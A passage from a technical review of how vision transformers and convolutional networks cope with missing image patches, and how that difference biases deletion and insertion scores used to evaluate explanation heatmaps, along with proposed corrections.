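RISE, the deletion and insertion tests, and Wu and colleagues' SaCo coefficient all hide parts of an image and record how the network responds. The results are easy to interpret only if the network treats a hidden part as absent. Older convolutional networks often don't. When half of each image is blacked out in small squares, a standard ResNet-50 classifies almost no images correctly, while many transformers still classify most of them correctly.

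### PatchDrop

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, measured how well networks cope with missing patches using a procedure they call PatchDrop. They set all the pixels in some of an image's 196 patches to zero and checked whether the network still classified the image correctly. The random version removes patches at random, the salient version removes the foreground first, and the non-salient version removes the background first. The foreground is identified from the attention maps of the DINO model. Percentages in the salient and non-salient versions are shares of DINO's attention, not of image area, so half of the "foreground information" may lie in a tenth of the pixels.

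They tested three transformer families: the original ViT, DeiT (the same design trained with heavy data augmentation) and T2T, which builds its tokens by merging neighbouring ones. They used ResNet-50 as the main convolutional baseline because it did well among the convolutional networks they tried. With a random half of the patches removed, DeiT-S still classified 70% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. ResNet-50, which is about the same size, fell to 0.1%, the chance level for 1,000 classes. The larger DeiT-B still reached 37% with 90% of the patches removed. Transformers also did better in the salient and non-salient versions of the test.

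The holes in this test line up exactly with the patches a ViT uses, which could favour the transformers. Naseer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other patch sizes, with the holes shifted off the ViT's grid, and with single pixels removed at random. The transformers stayed ahead, although they did best when each hole covered whole patches. With very large holes (a 4×4 grid), the gap shrank considerably, probably because they remove every cue to the object. The shifted grid hurt ViT-L, the largest model, much more than the others.

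Swin, which has no class token, also did far better than ResNet-50, so the class token isn't the reason. RegNetY, a stronger convolutional network, did somewhat better than ResNet-50 but worse than the smallest DeiT.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the images whole but shrank them to 128×128 pixels and placed them in a corner of a black 224×224 canvas. DeiT-S classified 62.9% of them correctly and ResNet-50 only 5.4%. Shrinking an image reduces accuracy somewhat by itself, but ResNet-50's very low accuracy on complete images suggests that the black area causes much of the drop.

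### Newer convolutional networks

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and its tolerance of missing patches is a poor guide to that of later designs. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) repeated the random test with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022 that borrows much of its design from transformers. It used 5,000 ImageNet images that are fairly easy for all the networks, so the accuracies below start high. T, S and B stand for tiny, small and base, and patches measure 16×16 pixels except in the last row.

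| Share of patches set to zero | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-S | ViT-B | Swin-T | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 96.1 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| 30% | 17.9 | 90.0 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 94.9 | 96.2 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 70.1 | 88.8 | 85.1 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 93.3 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 44.7 | 71.3 | 62.6 | 70.3 | 80.7 | 84.7 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 16.7 | 33.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 | 47.2 | 53.5 |
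| 50%, in 8×8-pixel patches | 0.6 | 23.9 | 58.1 | 25.9 | 40.0 | 85.4 | 88.4 |

ConvNeXt-B performs about as well as ViT-B throughout, and better when the holes are smaller. This is probably because 8×8-pixel holes cut into nearly every 16×16 patch and leave a ViT few clean tokens, whereas they line up with Swin's 4×4 patches. Swin is the most tolerant network in the table at 50% damage and above. When Malik and colleagues instead removed information progressively along one direction of the image, ConvNeXt was more robust than both ViT and Swin.

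Blacking out squares is also a crude way to simulate an object blocking the view. Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) made this objection to PatchDrop in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, and added that earlier comparisons had used convolutional networks with slightly outdated designs and training. They placed simulated objects in a kitchen scene, moved another object in front of them, and counted how many initially correct answers stayed correct. They paired each ConvNeXt with a Swin of nearly the same size and ImageNet accuracy. The two did about equally well under partial occlusion, but Swin did better under severe occlusion.

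In these results, transformers cope far better with missing patches than ResNets do, but a modern convolutional network can match a plain ViT.

### What a hole does inside each network

A convolution has to compute something at every position, including the positions inside a hole. Take a row of nine equally bright pixels with the value 5, and a filter that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour. The filter returns 0 everywhere, because there is no edge to find. If the three middle pixels are set to 0, the filter's seven outputs become

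$$0,\ -5,\ -5,\ 0,\ 5,\ 5,\ 0.$$

The fill has created two strong edges. Two of the four non-zero outputs are at pixels that are still visible, so the fill affects the output there too. Each further layer of this width spreads the effect by one more cell. In the first stage of ResNet-50, a 16×16-pixel patch covers 4×4 cells. If all the surrounding patches are black, two 3×3 convolutions are enough to mix some of the fill into all of those cells.

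An experiment by Naseer and colleagues fits this account. They set a random quarter of ResNet-50's internal features to zero at different depths. Accuracy fell to 0.1% when they did this at the start of the first of the four stages, and to 45%, 69% and 74% at the start of the second, third and fourth. Just before the final averaging step, where no convolutions remain to process the missing values, accuracy was still 76%, about the same as the intact network's.

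*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) describes layer masking, a way to keep the fill out of a convolutional network. To imitate running the network on an irregularly shaped image, the method passes the mask through the network along with the image and corrects the input and output of every layer. Cells along the edge of the masked region still need special treatment. In ResNet-50's first block, convolutions along the top of a masked square produced unusually high activations. The method counters such effects by giving masked cells beside the edge the average of their visible neighbours.

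A ViT can process a set of tokens of any size, so one can remove a patch by deleting its token after the network has added the position codes. The remaining tokens keep their codes, so the network still has information about their original positions. An equivalent method, attention masking, sets the hidden token's score to a very large negative number before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. If the class token's weights on three patches are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first patch changes the other two weights to $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$ and $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. Removal creates no artificial edge and leaves the ratio between the remaining weights in that layer unchanged.

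PatchDrop, however, fills patches with zeros for all networks, so a ViT still receives a token for every black patch. The tolerance it measures must come from how the network handles those tokens. Attention can treat them differently from visible patches because its weights depend on the content of the image, whereas a convolution applies the same weights to every patch. Naseer and colleagues plotted the attention of a DeiT-B on partly blacked-out images and found that the early layers attended to all areas, while the deeper ones concentrated on the visible patches. Token dropping therefore adds to a tolerance that transformers already have.

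### Missingness bias

Accuracy alone doesn't show how a network responds to missing patches. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) examines the wrong answers. The researchers removed 16×16 patches from 10,000 ImageNet images, blacking them out for a ResNet-50 and dropping the tokens for a ViT-S. As the number of black patches grew, the ResNet's answers shifted towards a few classes unrelated to the image, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A picture covered in black squares looks like a crossword, so the ResNet seems to classify the pattern of the mask. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, a change in the answer caused by the fill rather than the loss of information.

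As patches were removed, the ViT's predictions stayed spread over the classes in roughly the original proportions. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first, while the ViT's often stayed the same with large parts of the image gone. When a prediction did change, the researchers used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how closely the new class was related to the old one. By the time a quarter of the image was masked, the ResNet's predictions were largely unrelated to the picture, while the ViT still predicted related classes.

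This comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, because the ResNet's patches were blacked out and the ViT's were dropped. In a further test that separated the two, the ViT-S with blacked-out patches still showed much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. The ResNet also showed the bias when patches were filled with the dataset's mean colour or with random colours. Blurring reduced the bias but left enough of the picture for a person to guess the class, so a blurred patch isn't really missing.

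The bias also affects explanation methods that hide parts of an image, such as LIME. LIME hides random regions, 1,000 times in these experiments, and fits a simple linear model that predicts the class score from which regions were visible. Each region's weight in that model is its importance. Jain and colleagues computed LIME heatmaps for the ResNet with eight different fill colours and found that the highest-ranked regions agreed barely more than those of random heatmaps would. The ViT's heatmaps agreed perfectly when tokens were dropped, but only because dropping tokens requires no fill colour.

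They then removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many answers changed, comparing four heatmaps for each network: its own, one from a copy trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet, all four heatmaps led to about the same rate of changed answers, so the test could not distinguish LIME's heatmaps from a random one. On the ViT, the network's own heatmap worked best and the copy's came second, while the ResNet's heatmap and the random one had little effect. Retraining both networks with half of the patches removed from the training images made the ResNet behave much like the ViT, and the test could then distinguish between its heatmaps too. However, the retrained ResNet is not the network the heatmaps were meant to explain.

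Some of the missingness bias may lie in the last step of a network's computation. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that a linear correction of the class scores is enough to mitigate the bias in its experiments, although some kinds of network may be harder to correct. It also notes that nobody yet knows how the bias varies across datasets and architectures.

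### Limits of attention masking

Jain and colleagues concluded that ViTs don't need retraining, because a ViT retrained on partial images behaved much like the original. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) got a less favourable result in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*. Shapley values divide the credit for a prediction by comparing many subsets of patches, so they needed ViTs that respond sensibly to any subset. They tested ViT-Base models on images with random patches removed, using several methods including attention masking, black patches, and patches from other images, and measured how far the predictions moved from those for the whole image.

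Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two full sets of class probabilities. Suppose a network with two classes gives 0.9 and 0.1 on the whole image, and 0.6 and 0.4 on a partial one. The answer is the same, but the divergence is

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23.$$

With less than 25% of the patches missing, most methods changed the predictions only slightly. Beyond that, every method without further training, including attention masking, drifted from the original predictions. Covert and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on partial images. For each training image, they chose how many patches to show, from none to all 196, picked that many at random, and trained the network to reproduce the original network's prediction for the whole image. Because the network receives only the visible patches, its best possible output is the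 average prediction over all images that share those patches. A network trained this way stayed closest to the original at every level of removal.

After fine-tuning on partial images, the networks did about equally well with attention masking and with black patches, so the ability to drop a token outright gave no clear advantage. Missing patches did less harm on photographs with large objects than on X-rays, so the 25% threshold is approximate and depends on the data.

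The different measures explain only part of the disagreement with Jain and colleagues, because Covert and colleagues found a similar pattern for accuracy. The two groups also used different network sizes and datasets, and Jain and colleagues always removed half of the patches during retraining, while Covert and colleagues varied the share. Dropping tokens from an ordinary ViT is a good approximation when few patches are missing, but a much less certain one towards the end of a deletion test, when nearly all of them are missing.

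### Architecture or training recipe?

DeiT is trained with random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle of an image, and with methods that mix two images, such as pasting a piece of one over the other. This teaches it to classify images with parts missing. The standard ResNet-50 is trained without these methods, so the gap between the two in PatchDrop could partly reflect the difference in training.

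In the PatchDrop experiments, the original ViT models, trained without DeiT's heavy augmentation, also tolerated missing patches, but ViT-L was the one network that did unusually badly when the holes were shifted off its patch grid. Naseer and colleagues suggest that its size and lack of heavy augmentation may be the reasons.

Jain and colleagues trained both of their networks with only random crops and horizontal flips, without erasing or mixing, and the large gap in missingness bias remained. This controlled for data augmentation but not for the rest of the training, since the ResNets and the ViTs used different optimisation schemes.

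In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared more closely matched models. They trained a ResNet-50 with exactly the same settings as DeiT-small, and the two reached similar accuracy. They then corrupted patches with 15 kinds of natural damage, such as noise and blur, at the highest strength. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

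| Corrupted patches, out of 196 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 160 | 43.4% | 22.1% |
| 196 | 49.8% | 38.9% |

With about half of the patches damaged, the transformer made fewer than half as many errors as the convolutional network, so architecture matters even with the same training recipe. The transformer's attention maps showed less weight on corrupted patches when these covered the main object. But attention can also shift toward a harmful patch. A single patch that an attacker designed to mislead the network fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of the images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%, because the patch drew attention to itself. Corrupted patches still contain some of the picture, so these figures don't measure how well the networks cope when patches are removed.

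Other matched comparisons tested different kinds of damage. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) found that convolutional networks trained with transformer recipes resisted deliberate attacks about as well as transformers, but did worse on unfamiliar kinds of image. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) objects that the 2021 study made DeiT underperform by cutting its training from 300 passes through the data to 100 and removing augmentation. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) trained every network with the full 300-pass DeiT recipe, and DeiT-S was still much more robust than ResNet-50 to unfamiliar images.

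None of these three fully matched studies tested patch removal, so we don't know how much of the PatchDrop gap comes from the training recipe. The evidence makes it unlikely that the recipe explains the whole gap, but it doesn't show that attention is the cause, because ConvNeXt has no attention. Gu and colleagues observed that the type of normalisation, such as LayerNorm, also had a considerable effect on robustness.

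### Needing both patches or either one

Networks can also react differently to a missing patch because they combine evidence differently. Suppose an image has only two informative patches, a bird's head and its wing. The table shows how confident three hypothetical networks are that the image contains a bird.

| Visible | Needs both patches | Needs either patch | Adds up the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
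| Head and wing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only one of them | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two patches play equal roles in each network, so a faithful heatmap would give them equal scores. But removing one patch lowers the confidence by 0.8 in the first network, 0 in the second and 0.4 in the third. A deletion test would therefore give the three networks different scores for the same heatmap, even if the fill caused no bias.

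Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, looked for such differences in real networks. They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet images into 49 patches and searched for minimal sufficient explanations, the smallest sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the network's confidence on the full image when the rest are blurred. They then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the sub-explanations, the smaller sets that still kept at least half of the confidence.

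In the example, the network that needs both patches has one minimal set of two patches and no sub-explanations. The network that needs only one of them has two minimal sets of one patch each. The third network has one minimal set of two patches and two sub-explanations, because 0.5 is more than half of 0.9. Jiang and colleagues call this third behaviour compositional. They call a network disjunctive if it can reach a confident answer from any of several small sets, even if it needs every patch in a given set.

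| Network | Minimal sets per image | Patches per set | Sub-explanations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50, original training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, a modern recipe (C2) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Swin, DeiT-S and ConvNeXt fall into the compositional group. The ResNets fall into the disjunctive group, as do transformers trained by distillation to imitate the outputs of a convolutional network. Modern training gave ResNet-50 more and smaller minimal sets, and so more ways to reach the same answer, but it still had far fewer sub-explanations than ConvNeXt or the undistilled transformers. Training and architecture thus seem to support tolerance of missing patches in different ways. Larger minimal sets have more subsets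 to count, which inflates Swin's number of sub-explanations, but ConvNeXt's number is high even though its sets are small.

Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause by altering ConvNeXt and Swin one feature at a time. Narrowing the area that each layer covers cut the number of sub-explanations by about 40%. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation then cut the remainder by almost 80%, from 3,090 to 673 in ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in Swin. Layer normalisation, usual in transformers, works across the feature channels of one image, while batch normalisation, usual in ResNets, rescales each channel separately, using many images. Jiang and colleagues suggest that separate rescaling lets a few channels with large values dominate the answer, and they measured such dominance in the last block. Group normalisation, which also works across channels, behaved like layer normalisation.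 This is the clearest evidence that a difference usually credited to attention can come from another part of the design, although it concerns how the models combine evidence, not their accuracy under PatchDrop.

The size of the difference depends heavily on what replaces the missing patches. When they were filled with zeros instead of being blurred, the number of sub-explanations fell from 7,268 to 1,374 for Swin and from 5,360 to 769 for ConvNeXt, but only from 297 to 234 for ResNet-50. The groups stayed in the same order, but Swin's lead over ResNet-50 shrank from about 24-fold to sixfold.

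Jiang and colleagues also used cross-testing to check whether networks use the same parts of an image. They computed a heatmap for one network and used it to measure a second network's insertion score, adjusting for each network's confidence on intact and fully blurred images. Networks of the same type responded most alike, and distillation moved transformers closer to convolutional networks. Heatmaps from VGG19 scored 0.82 on ConvNeXt-T, but heatmaps from ConvNeXt-T scored only 0.65 on VGG19. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks such as VGG19 use fewer features, mostly a subset of those that newer networks such as ConvNeXt-T use. Missingness bias is another possible explanation. Jain and colleagues found that blurred patches still bias ResNets' predictions, so VGG19 may score poorly on ConvNeXt's heatmaps partly because it copes poorly with any partly blurred image.

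## How do missing patches distort deletion and insertion scores?

Every image in a deletion or insertion test except the intact one has patches missing, so both scores depend on how well the network handles missing patches. A network that loses confidence quickly when patches are missing has low curves in both tests, which gives it a good deletion score but a bad insertion score. ResNets handle missing patches much worse than most transformers do, so the deletion score tends to favour ResNets and the insertion score tends to favour transformers, even when their heatmaps are equally good.

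### Two correct heatmaps with different scores

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose an image is divided into four equal patches. A transformer and a convolutional network both rely most on patch 1, then on patches 2, 3 and 4. Each heatmap ranks the patches in this order, so neither ranking could be better. Both networks have a confidence of 0.9 on the intact image, and both tests use the same fill.

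| Share of patches removed (deletion) or restored (insertion) | Transformer, deletion | Convolutional network, deletion | Transformer, insertion | Convolutional network, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Area under the curve | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

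The strips under the transformer's deletion curve have average heights of 0.80, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.125, which gives an area of $0.25 \times 1.775 \approx 0.44$. By the same calculation for the other curves, the convolutional network wins the deletion test by 0.18 and the transformer wins the insertion test by 0.22. Researchers who reported only one score would therefore name a different winner depending on which score they chose.

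A simple model explains the result. Let $V$ be the set of visible patches and $h$ the number of hidden ones, and write the network's confidence as

$$f(V) = g(V) - b(h),$$

where $g(V)$ is the confidence that the visible patches would produce if the hidden ones were truly absent, and $b(h)$ is the extra loss that the fill causes. A deletion test with $N$ patches hides 0, 1, ..., $N$ of them in turn. An insertion test hides $N$, $N-1$, ..., 0. Both tests go through the same values of $h$, so the fill lowers both areas by the same amount $B$, the area under $b$:

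$$D = D^* - B, \qquad I = I^* - B.$$

Here $D^*$ and $I^*$ are the scores without the extra loss. $B$ depends only on the network and the fill. If $B$ is 0 for one network and 0.2 for another, the second gets a deletion score 0.2 better and an insertion score 0.2 worse, whatever its heatmaps look like.

The two shifts will rarely be equal. Confidence can't fall below zero, and a deletion curve is low from early on, so it can usually fall less than an insertion curve. That is why the deletion score shifts by 0.18 in the example and the insertion score by 0.22.

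Under this model, raw scores also do less harm when researchers compare explanation methods on a single network, because $B$ is then the same for every heatmap. Such comparisons are still common. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) tested a new relative of Grad-CAM this way on both kinds of network. Even on one network, the cancellation is only approximate, because the extra loss depends on the shape of the holes as well as their number. A thousand scattered black pixels create many more edges than one black block of the same area.

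### The pattern in published scores

Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023), in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, compared four explanation methods on a ResNet-50, a ViT-B and a Swin-V2, a later version of Swin. They used ready-made ImageNet weights and all 50,000 validation images. Occlusion hid one 32-pixel square at a time. Their own method, OSA-DAS, also hides squares, but instead of the drop in confidence it measures how far the network's last internal features move, over 32 altered copies of the image. Their main results average the three networks together. These are the separate scores:

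| Explanation method | ResNet-50, deletion | ViT-B, deletion | Swin-V2, deletion | ResNet-50, insertion | ViT-B, insertion | Swin-V2, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (guided version) | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.174 | 0.415 | 0.279 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.086 | 0.223 | 0.177 | 0.248 | 0.378 | 0.393 |
| Occlusion | 0.278 | 0.295 | 0.410 | 0.456 | 0.521 | 0.670 |
| OSA-DAS | 0.291 | 0.311 | 0.387 | 0.530 | 0.507 | 0.579 |

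ResNet-50 has the best deletion score for all four methods. For the first three, it also has the worst insertion score, as in the invented example. With OSA-DAS, ViT-B has a slightly lower insertion score than ResNet-50, but Swin-V2 still has a higher one.

These figures are consistent with the confound, but they don't prove it. The ResNet's heatmaps may be better at finding pixels whose loss hurts the prediction, and worse at finding a set of pixels that is enough to produce it. A random ranking for each network would have shown how much of each area comes from removal alone, but the table doesn't include one.

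Guided Grad-CAM, in the first row, is a somewhat different procedure for transformers than for convolutional networks. It multiplies the Grad-CAM map by guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient at ReLU activations, whereas ViTs and Swin normally use a smoother activation function.

### Starting confidence

Raw deletion and insertion scores alone are not enough to distinguish a network with low confidence in everything from one that handles missing patches badly. If the transformer from the example were two-thirds as confident at every step, starting at 0.6 instead of 0.9, its deletion score would be 0.30 and its insertion score 0.43, close to the convolutional network's 0.27 and 0.43.

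A network's confidence depends on how it was trained as well as on its accuracy. Label smoothing, a common technique, sets the training target for the correct class somewhat below 1, which tends to make a network less confident. Networks with the same accuracy can therefore start their deletion curves at different heights.

Some researchers plot the class score before the softmax instead of the confidence. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) defines both tests this way. Those scores have no fixed range, so their scale may differ between networks by any factor, and the areas under the curves can't be compared directly across networks.

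### The choice of fill

Which pixels count as important also depends on the fill. Suppose a network computes $1 \cdot a + 3 \cdot b$ from two pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and that $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$. Replacing a pixel with black lowers the output by 1 for $a$ and by 1.2 for $b$, so a good heatmap should rank $b$ first. Replacing it with mid-grey (0.5) lowers the output by 0.5 for $a$ and raises it by 0.3 for $b$, so $a$ should now come first, even though the network and the picture are the same.

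For linear networks, Picard and colleagues found that the best ranking depends on each pixel's weight times its value when zeros replace the pixels. RISE, occlusion and Integrated Gradients all give this ranking in this case. When positive random noise is added to the pixels, the best ranking depends on the weights alone. Their proof removes the pixels with the largest weights first, but adding positive noise to those pixels raises the output most, so the order that minimises the deletion score should be the reverse. Either way, the best ranking depends on the fill.

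Picard and colleagues then ran both tests on two real networks. They used eleven fills and 14,000 heatmaps for a ResNet50V2, a revised ResNet-50, and nine fills and 6,000 heatmaps for a ViT with 16-pixel patches. The fills included black, average colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. On both networks, the ranking of explanation methods by deletion score changed so much with the fill that the researchers consider the score unreliable for comparing methods.

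Insertion gave much steadier rankings on the ResNet, but they distrust this stability. They measured how unusual each image was for the network by how far its internal features were from those of the nearest training image. On average, the insertion test accumulated 80% of its score on images far from the training data, while the deletion test accumulated most of its score on images closer to it. In their view, insertion mainly rewards heatmaps that bring the image closer to the training data in few steps. On the ViT, insertion depended on the fill much more than on the ResNet, probably because of the architecture and the training augmentation. A fill that gives stable rankings on one kind of network may therefore not do so on the other.

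The fill can also carry information. When Picard and colleagues tested the ResNet50V2 on images containing only fill, it assigned some of them to a class with high confidence. A deletion curve ends with such an image and an insertion curve starts with one, so these endpoints also vary with the network.

Changing the fill alone can reverse a result. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) scored three explanation methods on handwritten digits (lower is better). With random noise as the fill, the plain gradient came first with 20.23 and LRP last with 25.19. With blur, LRP came first with 19.31 and the plain gradient scored 22.96. Both fills are common, so an author could pick the more favourable one without breaking convention. Black would be a poor fill for these images because their background is already black, so removing it changes nothing. A ranking in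 the wafer study by Jia and colleagues also reversed when blur replaced zeros.

Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that users have to choose such settings for each dataset, so scores can't be compared between datasets, and potentially not between networks. They propose ranking the methods under many settings and averaging the ranks. This makes comparisons between methods harder to manipulate, but averaging would not remove a bias that most fills share.

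### What the corrections do to the example

Several corrections address parts of the problem. The table applies them to the invented example, where a fair score should produce a tie.

| Corrected score | Transformer | Convolutional network | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion divided by starting confidence (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.29 | Convolutional network |
| Insertion divided by starting confidence (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.48 | Transformer |
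| Random-order area minus deletion area (higher is better) | 0.10 | 0.08 | Transformer |
| The same difference as a share of the random-order area (higher is better) | 18% | 23% | Convolutional network |
| Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.16 | Transformer |
| Position between the worst and the best order (higher is better) | 1 | 1 | Tie |

For the random-order rows, we assume a curve halfway between those for removing the highest-ranked patches first and the lowest-ranked patches first. With a single fill, the area under the lowest-ranked-first curve equals the insertion score, as in the cow example. The random-order area is therefore the average of the deletion and insertion scores, which is 0.54 for the transformer and 0.35 for the convolutional network.

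### Dividing by the starting confidence

Dividing each curve by its first value on the intact image removes differences in overall confidence. The cautious copy of the transformer then gets exactly the same scores as the original. Valois and colleagues derive a similar ratio for single occlusions. They define the responsibility of a hidden region as

$$r = 1 - \frac{p(\text{image with the region hidden})}{p(\text{intact image})},$$

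so a drop from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as much as a drop from 0.4 to 0.2.

The division does not correct for missing patches. Both networks in the example start at 0.9, so it leaves their order unchanged on both tests. In *Growing to See* (2026), a study of transformers that get larger during pretraining, two versions differed by only 0.84 percentage points on intact images but by much more when patches were missing. Both were transformers, so even networks of the same general type with similar scores on intact images need not have the same $B$.

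Small denominators also distort the scores. If a network's confidence in its answer is 0.05 and hiding a distracting object raises it to 0.10, the corrected curve rises to 2. A few such images can dominate the average over a dataset.

### Subtracting a random order

A random ranking contains no information about the network, so its deletion curve should show how much confidence the network loses from removal alone. The difference between that curve and the heatmap's curve would then be the heatmap's contribution. In the example, this correction shrinks the transformer's lead or deficit but doesn't produce a tie, and the winner depends on whether one subtracts the random-order area or also divides by it. The convolutional network loses confidence quickly whatever the order of removal, so a good ranking can make less difference.

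A random order used as a control must also make holes shaped like those the heatmap makes. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, removed pixels from ImageNet images in the order given by Grad-CAM and in random order. On VGG-16, the random order lowered the score faster, probably because random pixels leave holes all over the picture, while Grad-CAM's coarse map removes large connected areas. Subtracting the random result would give Grad-CAM a negative score, although a random heatmap explains nothing. Randomly removing blocks about the size of Grad-CAM's cells would be a fairer control, but each explanation method would then need its own.

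Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, compared random rankings with real heatmaps on ResNet-50, VGG, AlexNet (an early convolutional network) and ViT-B, with 10% to 50% of each image removed. When pixels were deleted, the two were hard to tell apart on all four networks. When the mean colour was used as the fill, they report the same difficulty for all the convolutional networks but do not list the ViT. If random and real rankings give nearly the same curve, subtracting one from the other leaves mostly noise, and this may happen on only one kind of network.

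### Subtracting deletion from insertion

The simple model suggests another correction. If the fill lowers both areas by the same amount $B$, then

$$I - D = (I^* - B) - (D^* - B) = I^* - D^*,$$

and the extra loss cancels. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed this difference in 2024 under the name Symmetric Relevance Gain. It measures the gap between removing the least relevant pixels first and removing the most relevant first. A random ranking should score about zero, because the two directions are then equally good.

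The correction removes most of the clear pattern in the figures from Valois and colleagues. ViT-B has a larger gap than ResNet-50 for Guided Grad-CAM (0.075 against −0.007) and occlusion (0.226 against 0.178), but a smaller one for Integrated Gradients (0.155 against 0.162) and OSA-DAS (0.196 against 0.239). Swin-V2 also has a larger gap than ResNet-50 for two methods and a smaller one for the other two. A consistent advantage on each raw score thus becomes an even split, as one would expect if removal itself had caused much of that advantage.

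The extra loss cancels only if both curves use the same fill. Using a different fill for each test, as Petsiuk and colleagues do, produces two different amounts of extra loss. The loss must also depend only on the number of hidden patches and be subtracted from the model's confidence. If the fill instead halves the remaining confidence, the gap between the two curves also halves. Something similar happens to the convolutional network in the example, whose gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16.

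Blücher and colleagues found that the ranking of six explanation methods varied with the fill, and that their difference score made the ranking more consistent. Picard and colleagues repeated the check on the ResNet50V2 with twelve methods and ten fills, and found that the difference score's rankings were as unstable as those of the raw scores. They attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's fills, none of which removes a lot of information.

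### Generated fills

If unnatural holes cause the problem, filling them with natural-looking content might solve it. Cohen and colleagues mask the highest-ranked 16×16-pixel patches and repaint them with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using the name of the network's second choice as the text prompt. If a network classifies a picture as a husky with wolf as its runner-up, the generator paints wolf features into the masked patches. The heatmap scores points only if the answer changes to "wolf", which excludes odd answers such as "jigsaw puzzle" that blacked-out patches can produce. They then weight the score by whether the new heatmap for "wolf" lies mainly on the repainted patches or on those that already supported "wolf".

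This test separated the explanation methods from one another and from random rankings on all the networks. On the convolutional networks, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked first with all the older fills, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad ranked first in the new test. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered maps had benefited from the unnatural holes they left in the image.

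The method works only for classes that the generator can paint recognisably, and only up to half of the image, because beyond that the generator often adds a whole new object. The weight depends on the explanation method under test, so that method is partly used to evaluate itself. The larger problem for comparing networks is that two networks can rank different classes second for the same photograph. They are then tested with different prompts and different repainted pictures, some of which are easier to accept than others. Cohen and colleagues also argue for their score because it agrees better with human preferences, but that is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

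Picard and colleagues have a different objection to generated fills, which is that they can restore the deleted evidence. Suppose a network recognises a husky by the snow around it, and a faithful heatmap ranks the snow first. A generator that fills the hole from the surroundings will paint more snow, so the heatmap gets a poor deletion score. They also show two very different masks, one random and one structured, that led to nearly the same repainted image and would have earned nearly the same score. Cohen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by prompting the generator for another class, though it still uses the rest of the picture.

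Picard and colleagues instead propose computing a fill from the network itself. They optimise an image until the inputs to the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that the image gives that network no evidence for any class. On their measures, this fill removed more information than the standard fills while staying closer to the training data. But the fills looked very different for each of the nine networks they tried. A comparison between a ResNet and a ViT would therefore use a different fill for each network, and the two fills might not be equally neutral.

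### Comparison with the best attainable ranking

The last row of the table scores a heatmap by its place between the worst and the best possible ranking for the same network and image. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, developed this correction for text classifiers. Their underlying score is the average drop in the output as the highest-ranked words are removed one by one, so higher is better. They first show that networks can score differently even with perfect explanations. Take two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1:

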